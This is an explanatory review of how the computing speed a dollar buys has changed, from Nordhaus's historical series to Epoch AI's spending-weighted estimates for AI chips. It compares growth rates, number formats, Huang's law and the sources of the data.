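# Trends in AI hardware prices, AI spending and the pace of technological progress

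## What is measured, and why do forecasters want it?

Research on AI hardware prices tracks how much computing a given sum of money buys, how much companies spend on computing, and how fast both change. It draws on chip specifications, reported prices, company accounts and the history of computers and other technologies. Much of the interest in the results comes from AI forecasters, because computing is the largest expense in building AI. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

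### Chips, operations and number formats

An AI chip is a processor that does many small calculations at once. Training or running a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), and the work splits easily into parts that can run side by side. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games, already worked that way. In 2017 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, added circuits to its GPUs only for grid arithmetic. Each of these "Tensor Cores" could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. Google and Amazon designed their own chips, the TPU and Trainium, for the same kind of work.

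The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (such as an addition or multiplication) on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can do in a second. Writers often confuse this rate with the total number of operations. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* uses the rate to estimate the total for training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's makers trained it on two graphics cards for between five and six days. Each card could do at most 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed that it ran at a third of that. Multiplying two cards by 1.58 trillion, by 0.33 and by the roughly 475,000 seconds in five and a half days gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, close to the 4.7 × 10^17 found by counting the network's operations directly. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a model from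 Elon Musk's company xAI, which is a billion times as much.

A chip's speed differs by number format. Precision is the number of bits (zeros and ones) used to store each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that a 32-bit number holds about seven decimal places. A 16-bit number is less precise but takes half the memory, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's speed. AI developers found that their networks work well enough with less precise arithmetic, and over the past decade they moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

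Saying that a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one means little without knowing how many bits each calculation used. Researchers handle this in different ways. Our World in Data compares every chip at 32 bits, which is consistent but ignores the faster formats that developers now use. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit separate trends for 16, 32 and 64 bits. For its price series, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones gets the same score either way, so a switch to fewer bits does not by itself count as progress.

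Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 on release in 2016, and its H100 cost about six times as much, $34,000, in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price-performance is still seventeen times the P100's.

Many users rent AI chips by the hour from a cloud company instead of buying them. The purchase price covers only the hardware, while rent has to cover the hardware plus electricity, cooling, a building and the owner's profit. Rent also depends on how many other customers want chips that month, so it doesn't always follow the purchase price. Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates purchase prices from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of large orders. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less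 than an outside buyer would pay.

### Moore's law is about transistors

The original claim behind "Moore's law" was about how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one, though people often use the term for any steady improvement in computers. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but that past some point so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put the cheapest number of components per chip at 50 in 1965, said it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

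Moore based the projection on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the article. In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the engineer Carver Mead gave the law its name. The museum also calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers used the schedule as a target. That is a reason to be careful about treating the law as a fact of nature that should also hold for other technologies.

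The components that Moore's law counts are now almost all transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. The amount of computation a dollar buys is a different quantity, though AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run prospects of AI, notes that people sometimes call its steady growth the "price-performance Moore's Law". The two grew together for decades, but neither implies the other. If a new chip has twice the transistors and costs twice as much, a dollar buys no more transistors than before. Designers can also get more speed from the same number of transistors by devoting them to grid arithmetic or to shorter numbers. Epoch AI lists better chip architecture and lower precision alongside transistor density as the main recent advances. A slowdown in Moore's law proper would therefore not determine what happens to the price of computation, at least not immediately.

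### Fitting a trend

Nearly every growth rate in this field comes from one procedure. If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, its graph curves upward ever more steeply, but the graph of its logarithm is a straight line. Del Sozzo and colleagues write the model as

Y = α e^(βt)

where Y is the quantity (FLOP/s per dollar, for instance), t is the year, α fixes the starting level and β the pace. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

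ln Y = ln α + βt

which is a line with slope β. The researcher plots the logarithm of each observation against its date, finds the line that makes the squared vertical gaps as small as possible, and reads off the slope. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1. The doubling time is ln 2 / β, since that is how long the line takes to rise by the logarithm of two.

Take Epoch AI's estimate that the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The slope is ln 1.49, or 0.399. The logarithm of two is 0.693, and 0.693 / 0.399 = 1.74, so the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 1.7 years. Some authors quote a slope as a percentage, others as a yearly multiple or as the time to grow tenfold, and the conversions are easy to get wrong. (Growth of 400% a year is multiplication by five, not by four.)

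| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 78% | 1.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 150% (×2.5) | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 400% (×5) | 5 months | 1.4 years |

Fitting a line gives a single growth rate whether or not growth was steady. Epoch AI fitted its line to twelve quarters, and price-performance hardly changed in the first six. The rate also depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%, because the fitted line also uses the ten quarters in between.

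Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the rate is 36% to 66%, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate about nine times in ten. Inflation adjustment restates every price in the dollars of one chosen year so that a general rise in prices doesn't distort the comparison. Without it, Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45%. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust their prices, so their per-dollar trends need to be adjusted for inflation before they are compared with Epoch AI's 49%.

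### Dollars times computation per dollar

Most forecasts of AI computing rest on one identity:

computation bought = dollars spent × computation per dollar

Spending multiplied by price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar gives a stock of computing speed. To get the FLOP in a training run, this stock must also be multiplied by the share of it in use, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed that the chips reach. The price-performance figure must be the average over everything that buyers bought, not that of the best chip on offer. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second in late 2025, while a dollar that Google spent on its TPU v6e bought 3.6 trillion.

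Since the two terms multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts growth in computation per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year and growth in hardware investment at about 2.5-fold. The product is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth the report gives for computation in the largest training runs over the past decade. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of that growth comes from higher spending and 30% from better hardware.

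Forecasters separate spending growth from hardware improvement because one could slow without the other. Growth of 3.75-fold a year multiplies computation by about 550,000 in ten years, but if budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, the factor would be 58. The two also have different limits. OpenAI argued in 2018 that cost would eventually stop developers from adding ever more chips, while physics would stop the chips from getting more efficient. A forecaster who is optimistic about chips but pessimistic about budgets can use the identity to work out how much computation would grow.

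This is only an accounting identity, however, and it leaves some things out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the product above. The two figures cover different periods, and developers can also train for longer on the same chips, which Epoch AI counts among the sources of growth. The identity also doesn't include better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues include them as a separate factor of about three a year, which brings the product to 11.25, and round this down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They warn that the uncertainties in the factors compound when multiplied.

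### Why computation, of all things

Forecasters would rather predict what AI systems can do than how much computation went into them. OpenAI looked at computation partly because, of the three things that drive AI progress (algorithms, data and computation), only computation is "unusually quantifiable". The company also observed that, within many fields, more computation seemed to lead predictably to better performance. Forecasters could then split a hard question into how much computation there will be and what it will make possible. According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when transformative AI might arrive has this form, and treats falling prices and willingness to spend as separate trends.

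The evidence for the link has since improved. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their training computation and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted an equation that separates the effect of computation from those of release date and developer. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 0.79 increase in the log-odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Among the best-scoring models, computation accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

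Across all 809 models, the share was 32%. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned computation into test scores, and among major developers the computation needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. Computation is therefore a fair guide to where the frontier is, but it poorly predicts how good a given small model will be. The frontier figure also relies on a comparison of two models, one from Meta and one from OpenAI, whose training computation differed by a factor of nearly 5,000, a gap so wide that computation was almost certain to be the dominant factor.

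*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) plots OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 beside the length of the tasks that its models can complete. Both are roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years would show this pattern, so the plot is consistent with one driving the other but doesn't establish it. The paper's causal link comes from its theoretical model.

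### Who collects the data

Most of the numbers come from three groups. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compiles several long-run series on computation per dollar, some of which start before 1940. AI Impacts has also studied how often technologies improve abruptly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute founded in 2021, keeps databases of more than 3,700 AI models and 180 AI chips, along with estimates of chip sales, data centres and company finances. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs for the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues. It also compiled a record of what it costs to run AI models on standard tests for *The Price of Progress* (2025).

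These sources share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Our World in Data charts Epoch AI's prices, and both MIT studies take some of their prices from Epoch AI. The older data have the same problem, since two of the four long-run series that AI Impacts compared come from a single list by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

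## How fast did computing get cheaper before AI chips?

The longest record of computing costs comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) follows the cost of arithmetic from clerks with pencil and paper in 1850 to desktop computers in 2006. Nordhaus found prices and speeds for 253 devices, including adding machines, mainframes and personal computers.

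### Clerks and computers on one scale

To compare such different machines, Nordhaus defined one unit of computing power as that of a person who, by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Early machines did little but add, so he rated them mainly by how fast they added. For computers from about World War II to 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which also accounted for memory and the time needed to read data in and out. For recent machines, he used standard test programs, which included chess, face recognition and fluid dynamics.

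A formula by Moravec shows how such a rating works:

power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The numerator stands for the information in one operation, which grows with the machine's memory and with its word length, the number of bits it handles at once. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Doubling the speed doubles the score, while doubling the memory adds only one to the numerator.

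Chaining several measures together could compound errors, especially over a trillion-fold change. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications (60 seconds) and a trillion additions (315 seconds). By Moravec's formula, those times made it 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. The chained index gave 410 billion. The two figures are very close, but the check covers only arithmetic, and modern computers do much else.

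Nordhaus calculated costs by spreading each machine's price over its working life and adding estimated operating costs. He assumed a 10% real interest rate, 10% annual depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. The result is closer to a rental price than to the purchase prices in most later studies.

After inflation, the cost of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, nearly all of it after World War II. In a statistical test for a break in the trend, 1944 fit best, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for some early machines differed by a factor of three. An error of that size hardly affects the result for the whole period, but it matters a lot for the century before the war, for which Nordhaus's first version, *The Progress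 of Computing* (2001), found a gain of perhaps a factor of ten.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Time for a tenfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | no clear trend |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 5.1 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 5.4 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 6.3 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 10.7 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 3.1 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 3.8 years |

These percentages are slopes on a natural-log scale, so 74.3% means the computation a dollar bought slightly more than doubled each year. The fast decline began about twenty years before Moore's article. It was uneven, and Nordhaus could not explain why it slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

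### Later series, much the same data

Several authors took the speed-up of the 1980s and 1990s as a sign that progress was accelerating. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and concluded that the doubling time had fallen from two years to one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested data collected by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee and also found growth faster than exponential.

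Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom forecast computer power for their 2008 study of what it would take to simulate a human brain. AI Impacts reports that they used John McCallum's price list and measured performance in two ways. Computation per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) when measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2) when measured in FLOP/s. AI Impacts thought McCallum's list was independent of Moravec's. But Nordhaus's 2007 article also takes performance data from McCallum, so its data overlap with Sandberg and Bostrom's.

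*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) extended Koh and Magee's series with figures from hardware review sites. It described computations per dollar as "still exponential", but processor clock speeds had stopped rising exponentially in 2004, memory per dollar was growing more slowly, and floods in Thailand in 2011 had raised hard drive prices. Muehlhauser and Rieber doubted that computations per dollar would keep growing exponentially for long, partly because of "dark silicon", the growing share of a chip that has to stay switched off to avoid overheating.

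### AI Impacts and the cheapest hardware

When AI Impacts compared these series in 2015, it concluded that computation per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the preceding quarter century. In the most recent stretch of all four series, tenfold growth took 3.5 to 4 years, but only two series had any data after 2002. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's, progress appeared to slow sharply in the last few years. The other was a Wikipedia table of cheap hardware that AI Impacts itself called "dubious". Its staff spent half an hour trying to confirm the table's 2015 entry but could not, and the entry was less than a tenth of the lowest price they had found elsewhere. The evidence for the four-year figure is therefore good for the 1990s but poor for the decade before 2015.

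AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked at recent years more closely. It considered only GPUs and Intel's similar Xeon Phi chips, because GPUs had become the cheapest source of computation, well ahead of ordinary processors, supercomputers and cloud rental. The first of its two datasets came mostly from Wikipedia and combined launch prices with theoretical top speeds at 32 bits (single precision). In these data, the speed per dollar of the best hardware rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

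The second dataset came from Passmark, a company that tests computer parts and lists the best-value GPUs. AI Impacts recovered old copies of the list from an internet archive, which showed what each card cost on that date. The very best scores came and went between copies. Because a real improvement should have stayed on sale, AI Impacts treated these scores as errors or quirks of the test and followed the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards, roughly the third best. Performance per dollar at that level doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold in 12. Neither dataset showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017. AI Impacts warned that it had found mistakes mainly by noticing unbelievable results, so the remaining mistakes probably skewed the data towards believable ones.

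Asya Bergal repeated the exercise with far more data in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). Bergal collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs, mostly from online shops, covering 2011 to early 2020. For each ten-day period she dropped the cheapest 5% of offers per FLOP/s, because some were for only one or two cards. She then fitted a curve through the best offer that remained. At 32 bits the price of computation fell by about 13% a year, which is tenfold in 17 years. Using launch prices back to 2007, it fell by 17% a year, or tenfold in 12.5. (To check that the list of launch prices had not missed a bargain, AI Impacts offered $20 in a Facebook group to anyone who could find a cheaper GPU than its best, at three cents per billion FLOP/s. Nobody claimed it.)

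The number format made a bigger difference. Computing took 10 years to become ten times cheaper at 16 bits, but only about 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add", the combined step that Nvidia's Tensor Cores carry out.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI converted the earlier results to common units for its 2022 study of GPU prices. Its table also includes an estimate by the Median Group, another research organisation. Epoch AI found errors in that estimate, which the group later corrected.

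| Study | Hardware and measure | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nordhaus (2001) | Mainly processors, MIPS | 1.6 years | 5.3 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Mainly processors, MIPS | 1.7 years | 5.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Mainly processors, FLOP/s | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) | Various, MIPS | 1.6 years | 5.2 years |
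| Median Group (2018) | GPUs, 32-bit FLOP/s | 1.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Bergal (2019) | GPUs, 32-bit FLOP/s | 4.4 years | 14.7 years |
| Bergal (2019) | GPUs, 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |
| Bergal (2019) | GPUs, 16-bit fused multiply-add | 1.8 years | 6.1 years |

The 4.4-year figure for Bergal's 32-bit result lies between her two estimates, which convert to 3.8 years using launch prices and 5.1 years using shop prices.

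Nordhaus's rate of 64% a year for the period after 1980 and Bergal's rate of 13% a year for shop prices are measured differently. Nordhaus's figure is a slope on a natural-log scale. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.303, so a tenfold gain takes 2.303 / 0.64 = 3.6 years. Bergal's figure is an ordinary yearly fall in price, so after a year a dollar buys 1 / 0.87 = 1.149 times as much. The natural logarithm of 1.149 is 0.139, so a tenfold gain takes 2.303 / 0.139, or about 16.5 years (17 with Bergal's unrounded data). Computation got cheaper between four and five times as fast in Nordhaus's period as in Bergal's.

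Much of that gap comes from the choice of years. Within Nordhaus's series, the tenfold time ranges from 3.1 to 10.7 years. The pace from 1975 to 1985 was about the same as the pace AI Impacts found for GPUs in 2017, and the next decade was the fastest on record.

Price estimates also depend on the unit used. MIPS counts instructions of every kind, including those that only move data around, while FLOP/s counts only arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom found that FLOP/s rose as MIPS to the power of 0.89, so a machine with ten times the MIPS had about eight times the FLOP/s. Katja Grace (2015) used their conversion to check Moravec's old trend line, which implied about 2.3 million MIPS for $1,000 by 2015. That is roughly $1 per billion FLOP/s, compared with $3 in AI Impacts' survey of prices.

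Nordhaus also priced whole computers. The processor accounted for $218 of the price of an $809 Dell in 2005, and the disks, case and software were probably getting cheaper more slowly than the processor. Studies that price only a chip or a graphics card leave those parts out.

Bergal found that shop prices fell more slowly than launch prices, even though shop prices also capture later discounts. Launch prices count each card only once, at its most expensive. Part of the reason is that her launch prices start in 2007 and her shop prices in 2011. When she started both in 2011, the time for launch prices to fall tenfold rose from 12.5 to 13.5 years. Old cards were also already discounted in 2011, so the shop-price line starts lower and has less far to fall. The best buy that March was a Radeon HD 5850 at $185, down from $259 at launch.

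Bergal followed the best offers, while Epoch AI fitted its main trend line to all 470 GPUs in its data. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose tenfold every 8.2 years, or every 9.8 years using only the best card of each month. A line through the best offers also rests on few data points, and Epoch AI distrusted the fast improvement Bergal found for fused multiply-add because it came from only nine.

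### Did computing slow down after 2010?

AI Impacts' 2017 and 2020 results suggested that the price of computation no longer followed its earlier trend. Coyle and Hampton (2023) tested this in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* by extending Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched scores on four standard processor tests to retail prices and fitted a trend line whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. For GPUs, they used Epoch AI's data.

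| | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processors, time for a tenfold gain | 5.1 years | 11 years | 71 years |
| GPUs at 32 bits, time for a tenfold gain | – | 7 years | 12 years |

(Coyle and Hampton give their rates as base-10 logarithms. Their "8% per year" for GPUs after 2015 is a gain of about 21% a year in computation per dollar.)

The fall in the cost of computing on processors clearly slowed. The 71-year figure overstates the slowdown, because on one of the four tests the cost of computation rose after 2015, and the other three average about 26 years. Even 26 years is almost no progress by the standards of the 1990s. The fall in cost slowed for GPUs as well, but the estimate after 2015 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 20 years.

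The date of the slowdown is less certain. Coyle and Hampton's working paper places it in the mid-2010s "but not earlier", while their journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), places it in 2010. The working paper's regressions show progress in processors slowing significantly after 2005 on three of the four tests. These regressions allow the trend to change only in 2005 and 2015, so they cannot show whether it changed in 2010. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 partly because chip makers could by then no longer add transistors without using more power, and 2015 mainly to space the break points evenly.

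Later data still show a slowdown, though for GPUs it was milder than AI Impacts first estimated. Epoch AI's figure of 8.2 years for a tenfold gain is about half the pace of the old four-year trend, but faster than AI Impacts' 10 to 16 years. All of these GPU figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers were abandoning. Bergal's 16-bit results show faster progress, but she thought some of it might be "catching up", as designers gave more of each chip to 16-bit circuits. Epoch AI found no significant difference between the two formats. Its newer series for AI chips shows a gain of 49% a year, or tenfold in 5.8 years, which is close to Nordhaus's rates for the 1950s and 1960s and well below those for the 1990s.

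## How fast does the computing speed bought per dollar improve?

Four main studies have measured how fast the price-performance of AI hardware grows, and their overall rates range from 33% to 49% a year. They disagree less than the older studies did, but small differences in annual growth compound. Over ten years, the computing speed a dollar buys would multiply by 17 at 33% a year and by 54 at 49%.

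Epoch AI's first study, from 2022, covers GPUs of every kind. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) also covers general GPUs, but this comparison uses its separate trend for chips that researchers had used in notable AI experiments. Del Sozzo and colleagues include only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers AI chips from several companies and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it.

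| Study | Chips | Speed measured | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2022: all GPUs | 470, from 2006–21 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022: GPUs used in machine learning | 26 of the 470 | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022: best value each month | 57 of the 470 | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, from 2010–23 | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 years |
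| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from 2007–25 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, sales in 2023–25 | Speed × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

### Which chips count

For the 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two lists, one of 223 GPUs from the Median Group and one of 413 from a 2019 study by Sun and colleagues. It removed duplicates and near-identical versions, along with all GPUs from before 2006, because those predate general-purpose computing on graphics chips and Epoch AI could not check their speeds. Researchers had used 26 of the remaining 470 GPUs for a set of milestone AI models.

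Those 26 GPUs improved faster than the rest, but the difference could be chance. The 95% interval for their doubling time runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the 2.46 years for all GPUs. AI laboratories may also have started to spend more on good hardware, since the older GPUs in the group offered middling value for their time and the newer ones were among the best. If so, the faster trend partly reflects a change in which GPUs laboratories bought. Epoch AI therefore considered a doubling time of 2.5 years the better estimate for the hardware itself.

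Speed per dollar grew more slowly for the best-value GPU of each month than for the average GPU, a statistically significant difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found something similar for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year. These 18 chips gained speed faster than Nvidia's other data-centre GPUs (69% a year against 62%), but their prices also rose faster (23% a year against 15%), so their speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly.

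Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing many kinds of chip in one trend. An ordinary fitted line gives every model the same weight, so a card that hardly anyone bought affects the result as much as the H100. They chose Nvidia's data-centre GPUs because Nvidia has over 90% of that market. Across all 102 of these GPUs, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled every 5.03 years. In yearly terms, speed grew by a factor of 1.62 and prices by 1.15. Dividing one by the other gives about 1.41, which agrees with the 40.8% a year that they found by fitting speed per dollar directly. (The direct fit uses only the 68 GPUs with a known price.)

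This narrower choice reduces the problem of rarely used chips but does not remove it, because a minor version of an Nvidia GPU still counts as much as a best-selling one.

### Which arithmetic counts

Both early Epoch AI trends use 32-bit speed, which misses much of what AI buyers pay for. Epoch AI reported in 2023 that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar of any chip in its data. But at 4 bits, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered roughly ten times as much speed per dollar as the Radeon.

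The average AI chip that supported the newer formats was about eight times as fast at 16 bits, using Tensor Cores, as it was at 32 bits without them. At 8 bits it was about 13 times as fast. Going from 32 bits to 16 should only roughly double the speed, and most of the rest of the gain came from circuits specialised for grid arithmetic. Trends in 32-bit speed leave out the eightfold gain, which equals about seven years of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for 32-bit speed, a doubling every 2.3 years.

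For each number format, Del Sozzo and colleagues use the speed of the fastest circuits on the chip, which are ordinary cores in older GPUs and Tensor Cores in newer ones. They do this because both share the same piece of silicon, so a designer who adds one has to give up some of the other. Nvidia GPUs from before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits and handled 16-bit numbers at 32-bit speed, so the study uses that speed for them. The 16-bit trend therefore includes two large jumps, from the arrival of 16-bit circuits in 2016 and of Tensor Cores in 2017.

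The effect shows up in a comparison with Epoch AI's earlier work. At 32 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, almost the same as the 30% they list for Epoch AI. At 16 bits they find 41%, and Epoch AI's figure is still 30%. (Even their 32-bit trend gets some help from shorter numbers. From 2020 it includes a format called TF32, which Nvidia built for 32-bit work but which has only 19 bits.)

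Epoch AI published its figure of around 30% a year as a rate for leading data-centre hardware (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). It divided the price of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs by eight, so the price of each GPU includes a share of the server and of the links between chips.

The economist Martin Baily and colleagues also estimated the trend at 32 bits, using a large public list of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and leaving out Tensor Cores. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily's group found that the price of computing speed fell by about 24% a year. This means a dollar bought 32% more speed each year if the figure is an ordinary percentage, or 27% more if it is a slope on a logarithmic scale.

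### Huang's law

The fastest well-known rate is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It describes the speed of Nvidia's chips without accounting for their price. In the version that Epoch AI quotes, GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or about 90% a year. In 2024 Huang described a faster improvement, a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. He was comparing the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations a second, with the new B200, at 20,000 trillion.

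Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the P100's speed is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers. The B200's speed also depends on "sparsity", a feature that doubles a chip's top speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero. They consider mixing these speeds questionable for describing the past and wrong for forecasting, since designers cannot keep cutting the number of bits. They also note that the comparison rests on only five chips or chip generations.

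Of the 1,053-fold gain, halving the number of bits twice, from 16 to 8 and from 8 to 4, accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity accounts for another factor of two. Dividing the gain by eight leaves a factor of 132 in eight years, or 84% a year. This is still faster than the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed since 2007, partly because Tensor Cores arrived during those eight years.

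The newer chip also cost around 6.5 times as much. The P100 sold for $5,700, and Epoch AI puts the price of the B200 in its most common form at $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing the 132-fold gain in speed by 6.5 gives a gain of about twenty-fold per dollar, or 46% a year before inflation. When both chips are measured at the same numerical precision and prices are included, Huang's comparison gives a rate close to those of the other studies.

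### Weighting chips by what buyers spent

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate deals with rarely bought chips by using sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025 it calculates

speed per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where both sums run over all 24 chips. TPP ("total processing performance", a term from US export controls on AI chips) is a chip's top speed multiplied by the bits in each number. The H100, for instance, can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800 trillion bit-operations a second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that comes to about 6.1 × 10^11 per dollar.

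The result is an average of the price-performance of all the chips, weighted by each chip's share of spending. A chip that takes half of all spending contributes half of the average, and one that hardly sells contributes almost nothing. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips give these averages:

| Quarter | Average speed per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
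| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Growth came in spurts. From early 2023 to mid-2024 it was only 6% a year. The H100 and its close relative the H200 took most of the money in that period (86% of it in late 2023), so the average stayed near the H100's own value. Then Nvidia began selling its next generation, Blackwell, and the average roughly doubled each year as buyers switched. The first Blackwell chip in the data, the GB200, offered 1.7 times as much speed per dollar as the H100, and its successor, the GB300, offered 2.3 times as much. (Both names refer to systems that pair two GPUs with an ordinary processor. The figures are for a single GPU.)

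The computing speed per dollar of individual chips hardly changed during the second spurt. The GB200's rose by about 2% in a year, and only because of inflation. The average rose because buyers replaced one generation of chips with another, and it had almost stopped rising by the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell made up 79% of spending.

Export policy also had a small effect on the average. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, gave about a third of the H100's speed per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of all spending from mid-2024 to early 2025, and without it the average speed per dollar in early 2025 would have been 9% higher. The United States blocked its sale in April 2025, which removed it from the later averages.

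### From the P100 to the GB300

Over a longer period, the same measure shows that chips can become both more expensive and better value. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, but Epoch AI estimates that it is roughly 200 times as fast, adjusted for bits. Using Epoch AI's unrounded figures, speed per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years, or 49% a year, the same rate as in the spending-weighted series.

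The adjustment for bits is meant to keep shorter numbers from counting as progress. It fully does so only when halving the bits doubles the speed, but on the GB300, going from 8 bits to 4 more than doubles it. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, at 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives a score of 36,000 for 8-bit numbers and 56,000 for 4-bit numbers.

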